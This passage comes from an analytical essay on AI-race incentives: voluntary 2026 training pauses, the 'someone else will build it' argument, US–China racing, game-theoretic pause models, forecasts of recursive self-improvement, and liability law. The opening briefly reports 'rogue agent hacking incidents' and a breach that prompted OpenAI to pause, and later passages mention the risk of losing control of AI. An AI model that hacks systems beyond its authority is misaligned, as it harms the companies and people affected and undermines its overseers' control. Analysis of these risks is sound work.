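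Other details are better explained by concern for others. OpenAI stopped work on Astra in August because of what the model might be able to do, before it had harmed anyone outside the company. Mia Glaese, who leads research at OpenAI, said that the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. The training time OpenAI gave up is stronger evidence of concern than the statement. But the July breach and the warning about Astra came within weeks of each other, so it is unclear whether the warning alone would have led OpenAI to stop training or to continue while it improved its security.

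Concern for others and self-interest would be easier to tell apart if a danger threatened only outsiders and nobody could trace it to the company, because only concern for others would then lead the company to hold back. None of the pauses in 2026 involved such a danger, so they provide little reassurance about the harms that matter most to the argument, which are those that would not hurt the developer.

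The pauses are better evidence of whether rivals punish restraint. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow there, writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that both were preparing to go public, and that AI stocks fell after their chief executives called for a slower pace. Yet OpenAI paused twice on its own and suffered no obvious penalty. Its revenue kept growing quickly between July and September. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Bloomberg reports, though it had postponed its listing until 2027.

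This doesn't refute the fourth premise. Customers pay for models already on sale, and OpenAI began selling Astra in September, so any loss from delayed training would appear later. Revenue might also have grown faster without the pauses. But a company can evidently stop some of its training for a few weeks without losing its place in the market. The premise is more plausible for a pause of six months or a year, which no leading developer has tried.

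An earlier case is closer to a pure test of restraint. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic generally didn't want to speed up capabilities progress, and it began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. No accident had forced Anthropic to hold Claude back, and the decision let OpenAI reach the public first, so concern for others is a better explanation here than in 2026. The case also supports the fourth premise, because Anthropic's restraint lasted only until others had narrowed the gap. Anthropic was also a small research company at the time, with few customers to lose and no publicly traded shares.

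These cases can't be used to measure the effect of rivalry, because we don't know how long each company would have tested the same model with no competitor close behind. Comparing OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 with its testing of models in 2025 doesn't isolate that effect either. Its rivals were further behind in 2023, but between then and 2025 OpenAI also automated its tests, released models more often and gained many more customers, and any of these changes could have shortened testing. A more convincing study would compare many releases by the same company and check whether testing finished earlier than planned when a rival unexpectedly announced a launch. It would need each model's original testing schedule and the actual dates, which companies have little reason to give to outsiders.

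## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

When asked why they don't slow down, AI executives usually answer that it would achieve nothing, because another company or country would soon build the same system. If they are right, a developer that holds back loses its position and makes nobody safer.

1. If we stop, someone else will reach the same capability soon.
2. It is better that we get there first.
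3. Our own work does not speed the others up much.

Therefore we should continue.

Sam Altman made a version of this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, before they founded OpenAI. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

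Anthropic developed the argument further in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which gives safety research as the reason for being at the frontier. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from studying them. A careful laboratory that stayed far behind would therefore be studying the wrong systems, and would have less influence on policy and industry norms. Anthropic acknowledged that this work could also make dangerous technology arrive sooner.

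Governments have their own version of this argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call "AGI Racing". It assumes that AGI will soon be feasible, that a state could dominate the world if it controlled AGI and its rivals did not, that a state's security depends on who gains this power, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

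### Whether others would get there soon

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, has made the boldest defence of the first premise. Its founders include three former Epoch AI researchers, Fortune reports. In *The Future of AI is Already Written*, an October 2025 essay, they compared humanity to a stream running down a valley rather than a ship with a captain. They pointed out that inventors often arrive at the same invention independently at about the same time, and that the peoples of the Americas developed farming, cities and writing despite more than ten thousand years without contact with Eurasia.

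This is good evidence that useful technologies eventually appear, but the premise is that a rival will have the technology soon. Writing appeared in Mexico more than two thousand years after it did in Mesopotamia. Nothing in this history rules out a delay of five years, and even that could matter a great deal to people working on AI safety.

Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has long argued against treating the technology as inevitable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people who fear a disastrous AI system can try to build a safer one first or try to prevent anyone from building the disastrous one, and that the second option deserves at least some thought. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, her examples of valuable technologies that safety concerns have slowed include nuclear energy, medical research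 and genetic engineering.

AI Impacts has since collected such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. One is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists has held back even research into it.

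Geoengineering is a weak precedent for AI, though, because its benefits would be spread over the whole world and no company could charge for most of them, whereas an AI developer can sell a better model as soon as it is ready. A commenter on the forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly argues that politicians who want to restrict AI will face more resistance than they did over nuclear reactors, because reactors took longer to become profitable. An AI system takes about a year to train and deploy, and may break even a few years later.

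Two other cases show what happens when someone defects. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no industry followed. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme even after signing the treaty that banned them. The United States did not restart its programme when it learned of this, because it had other means of deterrence and little use for the weapons. It would be harder to give those reasons for holding back on AI.

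In 2026, it is mostly true that if one company doesn't build a more capable model, another will. The best model keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so if one leading developer closed tomorrow, the others would probably match its latest model within months. This is not a reason to reject a joint pause, however. Each of five companies can truthfully say that the other four would carry on if it stopped alone, but not if an agreement bound all five to stop.

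### Whether it matters who is first

The case for the second premise is strongest when developers differ a lot in how careful they are. Suppose each developer in a race would build a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful newcomer would build one with a 10 per cent chance. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of winning, its entry cuts the overall risk from 20 to about 17 per cent. But if the others hurry because of the new competitor and their risk rises above 25 per cent, the newcomer's entry increases the overall risk.

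Developers are also poor judges of how careful they are. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace imagined people crossing thin ice towards a prize that all of them could reach by walking. One of them thinks sprinting might break the ice and drown everybody, but he sprints anyway because Bob might sprint, and he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob. This is the "saviour premium" again, and Bob may well reason the same way.

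Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that developers should advance the frontier faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot stop when a test finds it. A laboratory at the frontier therefore needs to be able to pause, and competition makes that difficult.

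Governments worry less about which developer is more careful than about what the winner would do with its power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He feared that without that lead, superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues think that fear is reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. China might go to war to prevent such a monopoly, and a government that won the race might not use its lead to work on safety.

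The winner might also fail to control what it had built. Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish country. Solving alignment would remove only some of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several catastrophes that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, including deliberate misuse, a preventive war and people gradually handing decisions to machines because nobody can compete without them.

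The first two premises are also in tension. If a rival is only a few months behind, being first achieves little, because the rival will soon have the dangerous system too. Being first brings lasting control only if the winner is far ahead, in which case it could slow down without losing its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that world domination might require AI at, say, level 30 when rivals are at level 15, and that such a gap would be hard to keep. They put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

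Someone could reconcile the premises by supposing that AI will soon speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a speed-up would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the lead would remain small, so a government confident that its engineers could control the AI would still have a reason to race.

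### What a leader does for its rivals

A developer can defend the third premise by pointing to how much the industry already spends. If four American companies plan $725 billion of capital spending in a year, one laboratory's research can look like a small addition. Anthropic could also say in 2023 that it had held Claude back until other developers had nearly matched it.

The premise is nevertheless the weakest of the three, because leaders help their rivals. Competitors can train their models on a leader's answers, steal its model, or learn from its success which methods are worth trying. Suppose there is only one rival, four months behind, and the leader stops for a year. If the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader, it catches up after four months and advances the frontier by eight months of normal progress by the end of the year. If half of the rival's progress came from copying,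 it moves at half speed once the leader stops, so it needs eight months to catch up and advances the frontier by only two months of normal progress. The more rivals rely on copying, the more a leader can slow the whole field by stopping.

A visible lead also attracts money and competitors. ChatGPT set off a contest between Google and Microsoft, although, as we have seen, people who know the industry disagree about how much time was lost as a result. Some competitors exist because their founders wanted a safer alternative. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly to prevent Google from getting there first, and people who left OpenAI over its direction founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk set up xAI in 2023, after years of warning about the dangers of AI. Each founder may have been right about the existing companies, but they also added to the number of companies at the frontier.

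Talk of a race has a similar effect on states. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024, Palladium Magazine) describes how AI laboratories and their investors moved over two years from optimistic messages to presenting AI as a zero-sum contest. Werner argues that this helped them win government support but also gave China a reason to join a risky race.

### Whether China is racing

The first premise of the American argument is that China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments had invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave many advanced models away. Fifteen months later, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,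 who concluded that American actors had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They also doubt that the US government consistently believes this story, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China some highly capable chips.

There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is about a fourteenth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so it looks more like an effort to keep up than an all-out race. But we can learn little about secret programmes from public statements and budgets, and Chinese policy could change quickly.

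Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think no state is in that position, because its own conduct affects what the rival does. An American crash programme could persuade China that it had to start one too.

Their argument that racing is against a state's interest is less secure than it sounds, because it depends on how well cooperation would work. Under the first section's payoffs, 3 for racing alone and 3 each for mutual restraint, holding back is as good as racing only if a state is certain that its rival will hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce the risks. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too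 is above one in three. They offer these numbers only to illustrate how the options rank.

They are less sure about deterrence. One proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. This could buy time, but better algorithms would eventually let a state do without the large data centres that make good targets. If the projects became hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles.

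### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the rival gives up. The United States started it largely because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but by the summer of 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale effort. Polborn cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise to keep a chain reaction under control and that Hitler disliked the prospect of setting the earth alight. Historians usually give more weight to the money and time a bomb would have taken. The Americans did not know that the German programme had largely stopped, and they kept racing against it for more than two years.

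In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. The United States continued work on its own bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested the first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

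Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because of the threat of a German atomic bomb, left when he learned that the threat was gone. Forty years later he described why his colleagues had stayed. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right, some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

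The comparison has limits, because the United States was still at war and the bomb was almost finished. A race that had barely begun would be easier to stop. But the case shows that a project can outlast the reason for starting it. If China abandoned frontier AI tomorrow, American companies would still have one another to compete with, customers to serve and data centres to pay for. Officials who say the United States is racing only because of China should expect the race to continue long after China stops.

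### When two states would agree to pause

Roussel and colleagues asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve the interests of two rival states. In their model, each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. The result depends on four variables.

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard. Racing against a state that pauses is worth 0.15 on the same scale.
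- The winner's advantage, *W*, is what a state loses if its rival wins safely. At *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a disaster would be, compared with a safe victory worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck rather than capability decides who wins.

When neither state is ahead, a state will pause in response to a rival's pause if

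*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) ÷ 0.3 − 1

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, that happens when a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A second formula shows that a state would pause even if its rival raced when a disaster is at least 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. The table applies these formulas to three capability gaps.

| Capability gap | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
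|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Pausing becomes easier if the winner gains less or luck matters more. At a gap of zero, lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, and doubling σ reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2.

Most people would presumably say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, in which case the model predicts a pause. States are racing or preparing to race, so their leaders either don't believe in a 15 per cent risk or don't think a disaster would mean extinction. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But most of this evidence predates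 the Trump administration's campaign for AI dominance. Two of the researchers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The model is a fair statement of the conditions, although it has only two states that each choose once.

### The exchange at Davos

In January 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers discussed slowing AI development at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. In another interview there, he said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wished for more time, but said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United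 States stopped selling China advanced chips, the pace would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

Players in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but only players in a stag hunt would be willing to pause once the others do. If the two men meant what they said, their companies are in a stag hunt and need assurance more than penalties. Amodei's insistence on enforcement suggests that he sees the rivalry with China as closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The statements are weak evidence, though, because a company that intended to defect would say the same thing in the hope that its rivals would hold back. A month later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, which a player in either game might do if it expected the others to continue.

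Chinese commentators have been sceptical of such statements. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the real motive was to maintain market dominance. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's publishing group. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told it that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other firms. The newspaper also noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing became public, and that the company had not slowed its own work. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a similar accusation of "regulatory capture".

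Global Times has its own reasons to discredit American companies, and a commercial motive would not make the danger less real. But cooperation in a stag hunt depends on trust, so the suspicion matters even if it is mistaken. Amodei's essay gave Chinese readers some reason for suspicion, because he also supported continued controls on chip exports to China and argued that democracies must keep their lead.

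In the model of Roussel and colleagues, chip controls would, by widening the capability gap, make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. As the gap grows from 0 to 0.2, the minimum cost of disaster at which the leader will pause regardless of its rival falls from 8.9 to 1.4, while the minimum at which the laggard will join the pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. Chip controls could therefore make it safer for American companies to slow down, as Amodei hopes, but give China more reason to refuse to join.

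## What incentives imply for forecasts of AI progress

A forecast of AI capabilities is also a forecast of spending, because companies have to buy chips to increase computing power and hire people to expand research teams. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A forecaster who extends these trends assumes that someone will keep choosing to pay for them.

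### Willingness to spend in forecasting models

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made that assumption explicit in a 2020 report. She estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and then asked when somebody could afford it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that the answer depended on hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend, defined as the most anyone would pay for a single training run. Cotra's central assumption was that this maximum would reach about $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the output of the largest economy.

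The assumption about spending matters as much as the one about technology. Cotra expected the amount of computing a dollar buys to double every two and a half years. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would wait almost 17 years to afford a training run 100 times as large. If its budget doubled every two years, it would wait a little over seven years.

Cotra set the path of spending in advance. In Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), spending instead grows faster once AI can do enough useful work for investors to notice. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, calculates how much it would be worth investing. One part turns investment into computing power, a second uses that computing power to automate tasks, and a third determines how automation affects output, consumption and further investment.

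An optimal level of investment is a useful benchmark but a doubtful prediction of actual investment. Investors may not believe in the returns or be able to borrow enough. Companies in a race may invest more than would be best for them jointly.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses revenue as evidence of AI models' capabilities. In its August 2026 update, it tried to predict when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its three methods was to guess how much revenue a company would have by then. Revenue at the leading company has grown 10-fold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year.

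Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, and the forecaster thinks such an AI would bring in $500 billion. At the past rate of tenfold growth a year, the company gets there in one year. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow and uses a rate of 5 to 7-fold a year. At 6-fold, the company needs about 15 months. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company uses to serve customers. If a developer kept its best model for its own research, it would earn less even as its AI became more capable, and this method would date the milestone too late.

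### If computing power stopped growing

Forecasters often combine hardware and software gains into one measure called effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method needs a third as much computing for the same result, effective compute triples. When effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, a 100-fold gain takes ln(100) ÷ ln(*G*) years.

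| Growth in training compute per year | Improvement in algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| none | 3-fold | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| none | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |

In the third row, companies stop buying more computing power but algorithms improve as fast as before. That is too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

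Many improvements also work only in large models. The paper discusses a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The last row of the table uses the lower rate. In the extreme case, an algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to use it, so capability eventually stops rising after computing power stops growing.

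But the search for large-scale methods may be a response to incentives. Companies that expect far more computing power next year look for methods that use it. If they expected no increase, they would probably look harder for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. The 11 years in the last row may therefore be too pessimistic.

### AI that speeds up AI research

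A more capable model can help its developers build the next one, which can help them more. Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing depends on three quantities, which Cunningham and colleagues multiply together:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms)

Progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. The first, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year. The last, the gain in ECI points from more efficient algorithms, is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For the product to exceed 1, the middle quantity, the gain in research productivity per ECI point, has to be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would therefore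 have to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points over roughly the period of this gain, so productivity grew by about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the 7 points from a tripling of efficiency would make research about 1.9 times as productive. Improvements get harder to find, so finding the next tripling just as quickly would take a threefold increase, and people and computing power still have to supply the difference.

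The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the average over those 16 points may understate the gain from the latest models. On the other hand, an experiment by METR suggests that AI agents run out of ideas quickly. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run.

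Progress could also speed up only on tasks where a computer can check the results, such as making code run faster. AI would then improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at work that depends on judgement, and it would bring in less money than people would expect from its benchmark scores.

AI sales could also create a feedback loop by funding more training. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 ECI points. In the AI Futures Project's figures, a 15-point gain is associated with a tenfold increase in revenue. If both relationships held, a company that spent a constant share of its revenue on training could pay for each tenfold increase in compute with the revenue from the last one. That would be enough to sustain growth without any help from AI researchers. This rough calculation overstates the loop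 because revenue also grew as companies found new customers and products. The industry as a whole also may not be able to buy ten times as many chips, even though a single company can.

### What the companies and METR have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several signs that the research loop is getting stronger, but none directly measures how much faster progress has become.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
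|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Choices between research options, Claude against Anthropic's researchers | Claude's was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Covers only one part of research |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |
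| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on running AI for coding | Grew 100-fold in six months | Measures spending, and the starting share is unknown |

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

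The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, whose scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The article also says that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

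If those reports were accurate, the loop might already have crossed the threshold. Doubling productivity would satisfy Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the internal model is less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. But the reports come from informal polls and interviews, and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much, and said that explaining exactly how could show rivals how to go faster. This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one,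 but the redactions still leave forecasters without that evidence.

Companies' public statements can also leave out uncertainty that matters to a forecaster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a doubling and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

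Progress looks slower in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark results would predict. Naam's and METR's findings could both be right, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and real work is messier. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his evidence doesn't show whether its models improved as slowly.

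### A lead that grows

The research loop makes being ahead more valuable. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its rival. If both progress at the normal speed, the leader will still be four months ahead a year later. But if the leader's better model doubles its speed, while the rival's model makes the rival only 1.5 times as fast, then in a year the leader makes 24 months of normal progress and the rival makes 18, so the lead grows to ten months. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this corresponds to making losing worse, which gives each team more reason to cut safety.

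Such a lead can be hard to see from outside. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have concluded that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Rivals also have difficulty seeing the lead, which would make the voluntary pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model harder to sustain.

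Rivals could slow the growth of a company's lead by copying its models. But unreleased models are harder to copy than models on sale, which gives the leading company one more reason not to release its own.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", without slowdowns from causes such as government intervention. Its earlier material had implied that its forecast dates accounted for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

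METR's report then changed the forecasts a good deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November. "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below 50 per cent.

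A forecast that assumes nobody slows down AI development leaves out the chance that people will decide to. Suppose a forecaster gives a certain kind of AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. A reader who takes the 60 per cent as the overall chance will expect the AI too soon.

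A conditional forecast is still the right kind for deciding whether to pause, because it describes what a pause would prevent. Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for an industry-wide pause. If they persuaded the companies to pause, the AI they forecast would not arrive in 2027, but that wouldn't show the forecast was wrong.

The condition also does not remove the need to predict spending, because "technically feasible" progress depends on how many data centres companies build, which is a commercial decision. In August, the project's model still relied on data last updated in December, and by then one of the forecasters expected more investment than he had in December.

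### When strong incentives are not enough

A company may want to expand and have the money, but be unable to buy what it needs. Anthropic had to ration access to Claude in the summer of 2026 because it ran out of computing power, according to West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier* (2026). Local opposition can also limit expansion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years.

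Spending growth also has to slow before 2030 unless AI makes the economy much larger. The four largest American technology companies plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion a year by 2030, more than a fifth of what the US economy now produces.

Investors could cut spending before revenue falls if returns disappoint them. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4 per cent over the next three. A forecaster who assumed that capability always brings in money would miss a fall in investment that began because customers like these gained little from AI.

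Forecasters can also underestimate progress. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute didn't grow any faster, so a forecast based only on compute growth would have missed most of the speedup.

### Whether the pauses of 2026 show in the data

So far, the pauses have not visibly slowed progress at Anthropic. Despite its pause in August, the company finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express. METR found progress at about double the old rate over a period that included the pause. Anthropic might have progressed even faster without the pause, but nobody outside the company has the data to tell.

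OpenAI stopped more of its training, and METR's report did not cover it. Naam's figures for OpenAI include the pause in August, but they show that progress fell short of forecasts, not that it slowed. The pause could explain some of the shortfall, and forecasts that were too high could explain some or all of it.

Even complete data might not settle the matter, because the pauses were so short. At 15 ECI points a year, even 25 days without any progress would have set OpenAI back only about one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A complete six-month halt would be easy to notice, because it would mean a loss of seven or eight points, nearly half the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

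## Laws, taxes and agreements that would change the incentives

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work voluntarily in 2026, and each decided for itself when to start again. A law, a tax or a binding agreement could make caution more profitable, but they would do so in different ways. Liability, insurance and taxes make developers pay for harm that now falls on others. Safety rules that apply to every developer stop a careful one from losing customers to a careless one, and agreements between rivals change how they compete.

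### Making developers pay for harm

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is hard with a new technology because nobody has settled what reasonable care is. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to pay for harm they caused even if they had been careful. A revised EU directive goes some way in this direction. It makes software producers liable, without proof of carelessness, for injuries from defective products sold from 9 December 2026, though the victim still has to show that the product was defective.

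Liability is a weak incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But the owners of a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, can lose at most $2 trillion. The precaution saves them only $1 billion in expected losses, so they do better without it. It would save the owners of a start-up worth $20 billion $10 million.

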